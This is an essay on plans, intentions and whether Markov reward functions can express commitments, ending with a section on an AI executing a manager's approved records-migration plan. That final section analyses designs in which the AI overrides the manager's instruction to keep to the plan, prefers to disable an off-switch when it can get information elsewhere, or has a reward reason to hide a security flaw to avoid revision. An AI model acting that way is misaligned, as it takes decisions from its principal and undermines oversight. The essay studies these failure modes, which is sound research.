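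The finding that few people are sophisticated choosers is better supported than the split between naive and resolute choosers. Naive and resolute choosers make the same bids, because both expect to carry out the best plan. They differ only at choices that follow a chance event, and only 6 of the 12 trees contain one. Hey and Lotito note that people give a different answer to the same question 25% to 35% of the time, so six choices are weak evidence for telling the two types apart.

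Differences in procedure may explain why York had a sizable resolute group while the Nottingham participants ignored everything that had happened before their choice. The York students had 15 minutes to study each set of four trees and could practice playing them, whereas the Nottingham participants faced a single tree once. The extra time and practice probably made it easier for the York students to compare whole policies.

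### Is it an intention, a penalty, saved effort or sunk cost?

Cheng and colleagues' evidence supports the view that people keep track of what they have decided. They also conclude that an intention is a distinct state of mind, because their MDP agents didn't behave like people. But those agents had only one kind of reward function, which favors reaching a restaurant quickly, and their states recorded only the figure's position. A reductionist can add the player's current destination to the state and have the reward function penalize changing it.

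Suppose each step lowers utility by 1, changing destination carries a penalty of c, and the drift happens when both restaurants are d steps away. The first restaurant is then d + 1 steps away and the other d − 1. Keeping to the first has a utility of −(d + 1) and switching has −(d − 1) − c, so the player should keep to the first if c is more than 2. On this account, 35 of the 50 students had a penalty of more than 2 steps and the other 15 had a smaller one.

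The same penalty doesn't fit the dot game. The curve Cheng and colleagues fitted to those choices implies that people found an old dot as attractive as a new one that was about 0.8 steps closer. It is plausibly worse to abandon a restaurant one is already walking toward than a dot one has only planned to collect. If so, the penalty depends on how firmly the person has settled on the goal, and a modeller needs to represent that as well.

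The penalty doesn't explain the forks either. It makes switching less attractive, but it doesn't make the option to switch harmful, because the player can ignore it. At most, the penalty explains why people prefer the open path at the start, since someone who will lose utility by changing her mind has a reason to decide late.

Another possibility is that people keep to a plan to avoid the effort of making a new one. The best evidence for this is in the workshop paper, where only 30% of players kept to the first restaurant when the experimenters added a pause of two or five seconds after each drift, compared with 70% without a pause. But each pause group had only 20 players, and the pause may have affected their choices by interrupting the rhythm of their key presses as well as by giving them time to think.

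People could also take the closed path at a fork to save effort, because they then have only one restaurant to think about. But the same reason would apply at the start, when they avoid that path, and working out which path is closed takes effort too. Saving effort also doesn't explain why it should matter that someone is reading a book in the same room. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people keep to their goals partly because this makes them predictable to others, and that they carry the habit over to tasks they do alone. That fits the results when another person was present, but in the reading condition that person wasn't watching the game, so it remains unclear what the players were responding to.

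Persistence might also be an instance of the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, people who were responsible for a failing investment put more money into it than people who weren't. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for this result. The restaurant players had taken only one step toward the first restaurant in particular by the time of the drift, because every step before they revealed their choice had brought them closer to both restaurants.

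Players who took more steps before revealing which restaurant they had chosen were more likely to keep to that choice, with the odds rising by about 22% for each extra step. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to longer deliberation. An ordinary sunk cost can't explain the effect, because the steps before the reveal helped with both restaurants, although players may not have separated those steps from the ones that helped with only one.

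The 2023 paper describes these patterns as existing only in human actions, which is true of its comparison with MDP agents but not in general. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and language models on a task in which they fill nets and can switch goals. People kept pursuing a goal long after it had stopped being the best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as people, while GPT-5 was more persistent and filled fewer nets on average. Persistence alone is therefore a poor test for a state that only people have.

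### An experiment that could separate them

The restaurant task could test these explanations against one another if the experimenters varied one feature at a time. They could show the number of steps to each restaurant after the drift, which would remove most of the effort of comparing them. If people still kept to the first restaurant as often, avoiding that effort would be a poor explanation. To test for sunk costs, the experimenters could place the restaurants so that some players had already taken several steps toward only one of them, while keeping the distances left after the drift the same. They could also have the computer pick the first restaurant and move the figure toward it before handing over control. People should then persist less if they normally persist because they have made a decision, but just as much if they dislike any change of direction.

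It would be harder to distinguish an intention from a penalty for abandoning one's own decisions. Someone who weighs a penalty against two extra steps has compared the restaurants, whereas Bratman's filter removes the other restaurant before any comparison. The experimenters could stop the game just after the player's first move following the drift and ask which restaurant was closer. A player who had kept to the first restaurant without noticing that the other was now closer would fit the filter account. The experimenters could also pay players by the step and increase the extra distance. If players have a fixed penalty, each should switch at about the same distance every time, but if they use a filter, switching should depend on whether something prompts them to reconsider.

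### Why behavior doesn't settle what is rational

Cheng and colleagues ask whether commitment is a "bug" or a "feature", and it could be both. Going to the farther restaurant was a mistake by the standard of fewest steps. But Bratman's defense of habits like sticking to a plan allows for occasional mistakes, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the habit serves the players elsewhere in their lives. It also doesn't show that the players failed to maximize their own utility, since the experimenters chose the standard.

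People's behavior is more relevant to the objection that nobody can be resolute. A person who keeps to a plan while preferring something else would be a counterexample. The restaurant players may be such people, but the experimenters didn't ask them which restaurant they preferred after the drift. A player who had come to prefer the first restaurant would not be a counterexample, because she was doing what she wanted.

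Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer say they are testing whether people obey separability, not whether they should. Most of their participants violated independence, and there was no sign that earlier draws affected later choices. Common behavior would be a poor standard of rationality, because someone who violates independence and ignores earlier draws can lose money for nothing, as McClennen's naive chooser does by turning down the side bet.

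## Whether a reward function can express a plan

A modeller can make the simulated agents in the restaurant task keep to their first choice by adding that choice to the state and penalizing changes to it. The larger state may not be necessary, since a better reward defined only on positions and moves might have the same effect. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns a policy from rewards, have worked out much of what a reward of this kind can express.

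### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, which an agent receives over time. If his "reward hypothesis" is true, and a plan is a kind of goal, then every plan has a reward function that expresses it.

The hypothesis leaves open what the reward may depend on. If it may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that preferences over histories that obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms always have such a reward. After each step, the agent receives the amount by which that step changed its utility:

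reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

These amounts add up to the utility of the whole history. But the agent may have to remember everything that has happened to calculate them, and if any utility function over histories is allowed, one can be found to fit any policy, so the hypothesis rules out no policy. The hypothesis is more restrictive if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action.

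### Three ways to specify a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something in an environment whose states and actions she can't change. She can tell him what she wants only through a Markov reward function. She might have specified the task for herself in any of these ways:

- As a set of acceptable policies. The reward must make each of them better than every other policy.
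- As an ordering of policies. This is a policy preference, though it may leave some policies unranked.
- As an ordering of trajectories, which are courses of events of a fixed length. For example, she may want Bob either to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or just to reach a subgoal within twenty.

Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of specification there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function exists.

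Some of these failures concern states that the agent never reaches, such as oversleeping, for a traveller who always wakes on time. If two policies differ only in such states, every reward function gives them the same value. Bowling and colleagues hold that a preference between policies must rest on a difference in what happens, so they don't regard this as a defect of reward. A person could still reasonably think that a plan with a sensible fallback is better than one without.

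Other failures matter more for plans. Abel and colleagues consider a grid where the state is the agent's position and the task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies do this, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

### Keeping to one side

The reason is easier to see in a smaller version of this task. A robot patrols a loop, alternating between a north corridor and a south corridor, and can walk on the left or right in each. Its plan is to pick a side and keep to it.

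Let a and b be the rewards for walking on the left and on the right in the north corridor, and c and d the same for the south corridor. The robot spends equal time in each corridor whatever it does. If it starts in the north and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, its visits to the north corridor have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26. Its visits to the south corridor have a total weight of 4.74. The policies are therefore worth:

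| North | South | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | 5.26a + 4.74c |
| right | right | yes | 5.26b + 4.74d |
| left | right | no | 5.26a + 4.74d |
| right | left | no | 5.26b + 4.74c |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. So no choice of a, b, c and d expresses the plan.

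Abel and colleagues use the same example with the names of the actions swapped in one state, so that the agent must do something different in each state. They show that a reward function still can't express this requirement if we change the discount rate or the way actions move the agent between states. The state doesn't record which side the robot used in the previous corridor, so if walking on the left is best in the south for a robot that has just walked on the left, it is also best for one that has just walked on the right.

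A reward function can express some tasks only if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. Suppose every policy is acceptable except walking on the right in both corridors. If the three acceptable policies must be equally good, a must equal b and c must equal d, which makes the unacceptable policy just as good. But a reward of 1 for walking on the left and 0 for walking on the right gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and the unacceptable one 0. A reward function can therefore express this task if Alice only requires every acceptable policy to be better than every unacceptable one. No reward function can express the task of picking a side and keeping to it, even under this weaker requirement.

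A reward function can easily express the plan once the robot has settled on a side. A reward of 1 for walking on the left makes always walking on the left the best policy, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a reward function can do the same for any single policy that picks one definite action in each state. The difficulty arises because the plan leaves the side open. Alice could avoid it by choosing the side herself, but the robot would then have a different plan.

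### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function for a task or determines that none exists. It treats the rewards as unknowns in a set of linear inequalities. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the inequalities require every acceptable policy to be better than every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in a single state.

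They ran the algorithm on small environments, most with four states and three actions, and so 3⁴ = 81 policies. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. A suitable reward function existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, which fits the patrol example, where the two acceptable policies have no action in common. One existed more often when the acceptable policies didn't have to be equally good.

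The experiment makes it unlikely that such tasks are only contrived exceptions. But random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so the experiment gives little idea of how many real plans no reward function can express.

When a suitable reward exists, an agent can learn from it. In a second experiment, the agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, and it slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. With the reward the algorithm found, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it tended to learn a slightly different policy.

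### The axiom a Markov reward needs

Bowling and colleagues went on to state exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences are over lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories, and they must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, named after the usual symbol for the discount factor (gamma). Under this axiom, putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so the event can't reverse the difference. The factor may depend on the event but not on the histories.

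Suppose someone would rather have fish than pasta for dinner, unless she had fish for lunch. Her preferences violate the axiom, because lunch can reverse her ranking of the two dinners. The patrolling robot violates it in the same way, because the better side to walk on in the south corridor is whichever side it walked on in the north corridor.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function of the form

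u(event followed by history) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(history)

where r is a Markov reward. The discount γ may differ from one event to another, and if it is 0, nothing after that event matters.

If one also allows factors above 1, the new axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a simpler condition that Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh had proposed and called "memoryless". It requires an agent that prefers one history to another to keep that preference when the same event comes before both. This is close to McClennen's separability, which requires an agent to evaluate what lies ahead as if the choice had begun there. An agent that keeps to the left because it picked the left earlier violates both conditions.

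In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues discuss a further condition, which follows from independence but which they find much harder to reject. An agent's ranking of the ways a history might continue should not change when that history goes from possible to certain. McClennen's resolute chooser rejects this condition. In the common ratio tree, she ranks the gamble above the $3,000 when she might not reach the choice between them, but would rank the $3,000 above the gamble if she were certain to reach it.

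The theorem identifies which goals a Markov reward can express, but not whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. Some object that people often behave irrationally, and Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This is a fair reply for someone who makes mistakes, but it doesn't apply to the patrol, because picking a side and keeping to it is a sensible goal.

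### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three classes of task that people often care about and find that a Markov reward can express very few of them. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, arguing that an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best one.

When a task has several objectives, each with its own reward, a single reward can express the task only if it amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose a writer is working on two books and wants the less advanced one to be as far along as possible. Working only on the first gives progress of 10 and 0, working only on the second gives 0 and 10, and splitting her time gives 5 and 5. She prefers to split her time. But in a weighted sum, the value of splitting is the average of the values of the other two policies, so it can't be better than both. Apart from trivial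 cases, a weighted sum also can't express a strict order of priority among objectives, or the aim of reaching a threshold on one objective before attending to another.

The result for attitudes to risk is similar. A cautious agent may prefer a sure total of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists represent this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a total equal to such a function of another reward's total, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent already has, and the state needn't record that.

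A suitable reward can exist, however, if the environment is shaped like a tree, because the agent can reach each state in only one way and the state therefore determines the history. The problem arises when an agent can return to the same state with a different history. This can't happen in the decision trees of Hammond and McClennen, where one can attach a utility to the end of each branch.

The remaining class consists of tasks about what the agent could do. For example, an agent told to always be able to return to its starting point can comply without ever returning. If the designer fully understands the environment, a Markov reward can express this instruction, for instance by penalizing every state from which the agent can't get back. But no single reward expresses it in all environments, because locking one door can change which states those are. A reward for keeping two job offers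 open while deciding between them would likewise have to change whenever an employer changed its deadline.

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives the agent several rewards and counts a policy as acceptable if its total for each reward reaches a threshold. In the patrol, we can give 1 point for walking on the left in the north and 1 point for walking on the right in the south, and require a total of at least 2 and at most 8. The upper limit is a threshold on a second reward, which is the negative of the first. Always walking on the left earns 5.26 and always walking on the right earns 4.74, so both meet the requirement. The unacceptable policies earn 10 and 0, which are outside these limits. Miura proves that a similar construction exists for every set of deterministic policies, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy visit the same states and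 take the same actions equally often.

This doesn't fully capture the plan. A robot that tosses a coin in every corridor earns 5 on average and passes, although it keeps changing sides. Adding more rewards and thresholds wouldn't exclude it, because rewards of this kind depend only on how often, on average, a robot walks on each side of each corridor, and those averages are the same for a robot that tosses a coin once and keeps to the result. Thresholds also have the same problem as Roy's filter, since Bowling and colleagues show that maximizing one reward subject to a threshold on another can violate independence.

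### Goals beyond a single reward

Researchers building on these results have since considered what besides a reward function might represent a goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field should reconsider three assumptions that have shaped it, including the reward hypothesis.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argue that living things violate two of its axioms. They claim that completeness fails because evolution produces species in separate niches that nobody can rank against one another. That seems to be a fact about evolution rather than about any particular animal's preferences. Their argument about independence is stronger. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death within some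 limit, so its best policy may be to forage only half the time. No single reward makes such a mixture better than both always foraging and never foraging, because the mixture's expected reward is an average of theirs.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose planning without reward. In their main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain door on the way and drink often enough to stay alive. A logical state records which errands it has finished. One function gives the probability that an action completes a goal, and another gives the probability that the action breaks no constraint. The agent looks for the policy most likely to succeed without breaking a constraint. If several are equally likely to, it picks the fastest.

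They object that reward merges everything into one number, from which nobody can tell what the agent is likely to bring about. Their method instead records the probability of each success and failure and when it would happen. But the equation that selects the most reliable policies has the same form as the one Bowling and colleagues derive for a Markov reward. The probability of completing the goal at this step takes the place of the reward, and the probability that the task is still going takes the place of the discount. Their agent therefore does maximize a reward when it chooses for reliability. The main differences are the rule for ties and the information the agent keeps about its own prospects. That information would also help someone check its plan.

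Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare ways of representing goals to languages. In their analogy, a reward function is like a sentence, and its meaning is a preference over policies. They list several languages that can express more than Markov reward can, including strict priorities, formulas about the order of events, and small programs that produce rewards. They also restate the 2021 theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment had a set of policies that Markov reward cannot express. If there is only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set. An inexpressible set requires at least two states, so that which actions are acceptable in one can depend on what the agent does in the other.

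### Adding memory to the state

The failures come from what the state leaves out, so the standard repair is to add the missing information. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives a general method for rewards that depend on history. For each condition that earns a reward, one builds an automaton, a device with a finite number of internal states that changes state as events occur, and pairs its internal state with the state of the environment. The reward depends only on this pair, so it is Markov again.

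For the patrol, the memory needs to hold only "none", "left" or "right". Suppose it records the side the robot walked on in the previous corridor, and the robot earns 1 whenever it walks on the remembered side. The robot earns nothing in the first corridor because the memory holds "none", so a robot that always keeps to one side earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9. The table compares this reward with those that use only the corridor and the side.

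| Policy | 1 for walking on the left | Miura's points (2 to 8 is acceptable) | 1 for the remembered side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 5.26 | 9 |
| Always right | 0 | 4.74 | 9 |
| Left in the north, right in the south | 5.26 | 10 | 0 |
| Right in the north, left in the south | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in every corridor | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Only the last column separates both acceptable policies from all the others, including the coin-tossing one.

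The designer still has to decide what the memory should record. Under the reward above, a robot that keeps to the left, then switches to the right in the sixth corridor and stays there, loses little, earning 8.41 instead of 9, because the remembered side is the right from the seventh corridor on. If the memory instead holds the side the robot picked at the start, the same robot earns only 3.1 and would do better to go back to the left. Both versions rank the two acceptable policies above all the others in the table, although the second gives 4.26 instead of 0 to the policies that change sides in every corridor. The two versions differ mainly in whether they count an agent that changes course as having adopted a new plan or as still breaking the old one.

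Plans to do things in a certain order need memory for another reason. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with room A to the left and room B to the right, and has to visit A before B. It must go left the first time it is in the hall and right the next time. If the state is only the robot's position, both visits to the hall are the same state. So if a Markov reward made going to A and then B optimal, going right would be optimal whenever the robot is in the hall, and going straight to B would be just as good.

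Adding a record of whether the robot has visited A solves the problem. The task ends when the robot enters B, and the robot earns 1 if it has already visited A and 0 otherwise. The correct trip takes three moves, so with a discount of 0.9 it is worth 0.9² = 0.81, while going straight to B is worth 0.

The robot also needs access to this record. If the designer keeps track of the visits and gives the reward, but the robot sees only its position, a fixed move in the hall earns it nothing, because it would either go straight to B or return to A forever. The best it can do is go left at random about 70% of the time, which is worth 0.39. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) deals with an agent in this position. In its example, the agent earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet received it. The agent keeps records of rewarded and unrewarded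 attempts and learns from them what to add to its state.

Researchers now often write the memory and the reward together as a "reward machine", in which events move the machine between states and each move may earn a reward. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) is an office where an agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for finishing three errands in the right order. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to rewards with random noise, which ordinary reward machines can't represent. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary language and connects the machine to what the agent sees.

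An agent that remembers many commitments has far more states to learn about, since ten yes-or-no records give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for every position. Some goals also need more memory than any machine with a fixed number of states has. An agent that has to return exactly as many tools as it borrowed must count them, and such a machine can count only up to some limit.

### Whether the plan is in the reward or in the state

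After the repair, the patrolling robot maximizes a Markov reward and keeps to its side. But the reward function is the same for left and right, so it expresses only the general aim of keeping to whichever side the robot has picked. The choice itself is stored in the robot's memory, which is part of the state.

A reductionist can reply that the memory is only a fact about the robot's situation, like a ticket the traveller has already bought. The robot ranks policies over the larger set of states by their expected reward, and this ranking is enough to predict what it does. This is correct, and it answers the charge that expected-utility theory can't handle such plans. But the state now contains a record of what the robot has picked, which persists and guides its later choices, much as Bratman says intentions do. The theory represents the plan by taking this record as given, and doesn't reduce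 it to the robot's rewards.

The record is still not an intention, because it stores only what the robot has done. A robot that has decided to go left but hasn't set off has the same empty memory as one that hasn't decided. A modeller could treat deciding as an action that sets the memory, much as van Hees and Roy make forming an intention a move in the tree. The robot would then need a reward for acting as it had decided, and this would raise the same difficulties as the traveller's bonus for planned outcomes, which gave her a reason to plan things she was going to do anyway. The modeller would also have to specify when the robot may change its decision.

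Abel and Ho's comparison with language suggests a different answer. If the meaning of a goal is a preference over policies, then the division between reward and state is a matter of notation, and two ways of writing the same preference express the same goal. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience will come down to some kind of preference relation, which is close to the reductive view. But they also think the choice of notation can matter to the person using it. By this standard, eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but the second is probably easier to plan with, because one can start by thinking of a single dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

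## An AI that serves a person's adopted plan

When a person carries out her own plan, it may not matter whether a theorist records the plan in her reward or in her state. The difference matters more when she hands the plan to an AI, because her decision can then conflict with the AI's own estimate of what she wants.

Suppose a manager has approved a plan for moving her company's records to a new system. The AI will copy everything across, run the old and new systems side by side for two weeks, and then switch off the old one. After the copying, the AI calculates that skipping the two weeks would suit her preferences better, with a value of 11 compared with 10 for the plan. But it may have missed a commitment, such as a promise that the auditors could use the old system until the end of the month, and breaking that promise would reduce the value of the shorter course by 5.

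The manager is the AI's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The AI's designer could have built it to maximize its estimate of her reward, to maximize a reward for following the plan, or to treat the plan as a limit on what it may do.

### Estimating the reward behind the plan

An AI that maximizes its estimate of the manager's reward uses the plan as evidence. Her approval suggests that the two weeks serve some purpose, which raises p, the chance that the AI has missed a commitment. After this update, departing from the plan is worth 11 − 5p and keeping to it is worth 10. If p is 0.3, departing is worth 9.5, so the AI keeps to the plan. If p is 0.1, departing is worth 10.5, so the AI skips the two weeks, even though the manager has not revised the plan.

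Defenders of this design usually start from assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which a human and a robot take turns acting toward the human's objective, which only the human knows at first. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human gets what she wants, which it has to learn from her behavior. Early studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

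Defenders point out that an AI unsure of the reward has its own reason to consult the manager. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the shared reward is the value of the finished task minus a penalty for the actions the user and the assistant take to finish it, so the assistant can weigh asking against acting. Suppose asking the manager lowers the reward by 0.2 and she answers correctly. Before that 0.2 is subtracted, the AI gets 10 if there is a commitment, which has probability p, and 11 if there isn't, so asking is worth 11 − p − 0.2.

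| Chance of a missed commitment | Keep to the plan | Depart | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 10.9 | 10.78 |

The AI that departed at 0.1 now asks first. It departs without asking only if p is below 0.05.

The off-switch game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to shutting an AI down. If the human switches the AI off, that is evidence that continuing would have been bad by the AI's own standard, so an uncertain AI has a reason to leave the switch working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) pairs this result with one by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who showed that when people make mistakes, an AI that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that obeys them literally. For example, if the manager's list names the payroll records twice and leaves out the pension records, she wouldn't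 want the AI to copy payroll twice and skip the pension records.

The same allowance for mistakes can make the AI override the manager. Suppose p is 0.1 and she tells the AI, without giving a reason, to keep to the plan. The AI believes she would certainly say this if there were a commitment, and would say it half the time if there weren't, because she dislikes late changes. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a commitment rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18. Departing is still worth about 10.1, so the AI departs against her instruction. It had no reason to ask her, because it would have departed whatever she answered.

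This fits the general results. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot never disables its off-switch if the human is fully rational. If she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even uncertainty may not be enough. *The Veto Variable* also reports, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognized, that an AI that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide. An AI that could learn about the auditors from the manager's email wouldn't need to consult her.

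Defenders can reply that the AI's reward omits her wish to make this decision herself. There is some evidence that people care about this. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted that an agent had gone beyond what they authorized, even when they rated the result a success. If an unauthorized departure loses her another 2 units, departing at a chance of 0.1 is worth only 8.5, and the AI keeps to the plan. But if the shorter course were worth 13 instead of 11, departing would be worth 10.5 again. Any fixed loss gives her authority a limited value, which a good enough alternative will outweigh. Defenders may accept this, since most people would want an assistant to break a plan to prevent a disaster. Departures for small gains that only the AI can see are harder to accept.

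### Doubts about the reward

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that an AI should serve a person by satisfying her preferences as well as possible. This idea is one of four assumptions they call "preferentist". The others are that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

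One of their objections is that people can't always compare options. Suppose the manager chose the new system over a cheaper one that protects privacy less well. She couldn't say which was better overall, but she had to choose one. If an AI later values the cheaper system at 11 and hers at 10, it has made a comparison that she never made, rather than discovered her preference. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this objection against assistance games in particular, which treat a person's utility function as uncertain but assume that she has one.

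They also object that preferences change. If the manager changes her mind because she has learned something, the AI can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But people sometimes come to value different things without becoming better informed. Serving whatever she wants now gives the AI an incentive to shift her preferences, and combining her preferences from different times requires weights that nobody knows how to set. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an AI aligned to a snapshot of her preferences may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. Plans matter here because a person who expects to waver can settle in advance what she will do.

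Assistance games do not represent such a decision separately. In the repeated game that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyzes, the human's policy maps her private preference to an action, and the assistant sees only the action. As with the two travellers who had the same utilities, the model does not distinguish a manager who has decided on the overlap from one who is still considering it. A modeller could add the decision to the state, as with the patrolling robot's memory, but would then have to specify how much the decision should count.

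Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single learned reward can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. Moving records is fairly similar to these tasks, so their criticism applies less strongly here than it would if the AI were helping the manager decide whether to close a department.

For assistants with a wider scope, they propose aligning the AI with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with a person's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, and it helps her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. They suggest that training on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, is already a step in this direction. But the ideal doesn't settle what to do about the records. In their account, a good assistant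 recognizes that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. An AI could use this to justify skipping the two weeks, on the grounds that the manager values speed, or keeping to them, on the grounds that she values making the decision herself.

Some later work keeps the assistance game but changes the preferences in it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for people who can't rank every pair of options, and its robot recommends actions that improve on the status quo. Suppose the shorter course beats the plan 11 to 10 if speed matters most but loses 8 to 10 if security does. If the plan is the status quo, the shorter course isn't a clear improvement, so the robot wouldn't recommend it. This protects the plan in some cases, but only because the plan is the status quo. Before the manager approved it, the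 status quo was to leave the records where they were.

Others have made the same criticism, but the usual practice has not changed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preferentist approach as dominant and criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as static. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), these methods also do not distinguish feedback that reflects a deep moral commitment from feedback that reflects a passing preference.

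Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give an argument that would apply even if everyone had a well-defined utility function. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the AI brought them about. A designer can communicate only so much about what she wants, so the AI pursues an approximation. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed approximation will end in catastrophe, whereas random or simple behavior would be safe. The proof doesn't directly apply to an AI that keeps learning the reward, because its approximation isn't fixed, but a smaller version of the problem remains. If the AI compares hundreds of ways to move the records and picks the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high.

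### Rewarding the AI for following the plan

A designer could avoid estimating preferences by giving the AI 1 point for each step it completes as written. The AI would then keep to the two weeks whether the chance was 0.1 or 0.01.

It would also do so if the reason for the plan had disappeared. Suppose someone discovers a security flaw in the old system that exposes the records every day it runs. The manager would want to know, and would probably switch it off, but the AI still earns its points by keeping the system running.

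The reward may also give the AI a reason to prevent a revision. If eight steps remain and the manager switches to a plan with only five, the AI would lose 3 points, so it would do better if she didn't hear about the flaw in her current plan. The designer could credit the AI with the lost points whenever she revises. The AI would then have no reason to hide the flaw, but no reason to report it either. If the credit were slightly too large, the AI would have a reason to get her to revise plans that were fine.

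One could also reward the share of the current plan that the AI completes, whichever plan that is. The AI then has a reason to suggest plans that are easy to complete, much as the traveller's bonus gave her a reason to plan breakfast.

Researchers who measure how well AI agents follow plans have to define adherence. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs an AI judge to count any omitted sub-task as a failure of adherence, whatever the effect on the final result, but also to consider whether the agent replanned. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) counts only the steps that are still needed, so it doesn't penalize an agent for skipping obsolete ones. Both mostly concern plans that the agent made itself. If a designer trained an AI for the manager on the stricter measure, the AI would learn to keep the old system running. The other measure requires somebody to decide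 which steps are obsolete, and if the AI decides, it can drop the two weeks by judging them unnecessary.

### Leaving revision to the principal

The AI could instead use the plan as a filter, as Bratman did when he ruled out the limousine, and compare only the actions that fit the plan. It would still use its estimate of the manager's preferences for whatever the plan leaves open, such as which department's records to copy first. If it found a course of action that seemed better, it would tell her and keep to the plan unless she changed it.

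At a chance of 0.3 or 0.1, this AI acts the same as one that estimates the reward and can ask. They differ when the AI is confident. At 0.02 this AI still asks, which is worth 10.78, while departing from the plan would be worth 10.9, so the manager gives up 0.12 on average to keep the decision. If the AI can't reach her, she gives up 0.9. Its choices also may not fit any utility function, a drawback it shares with Roy's filter.

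Someone has to decide which alternatives are worth reporting. If the AI reported every improvement, delegating the move might save the manager little work. Tewari's thresholds for repairing or replacing a plan could help here, if the AI used them to decide when to propose a change rather than when to make one. The manager could also attach conditions to the plan, such as requiring the AI to consult her if either system develops a security problem. *Proactive AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to conversation, in which a system stores the messages it plans to send later, together with occasions for reconsidering them.

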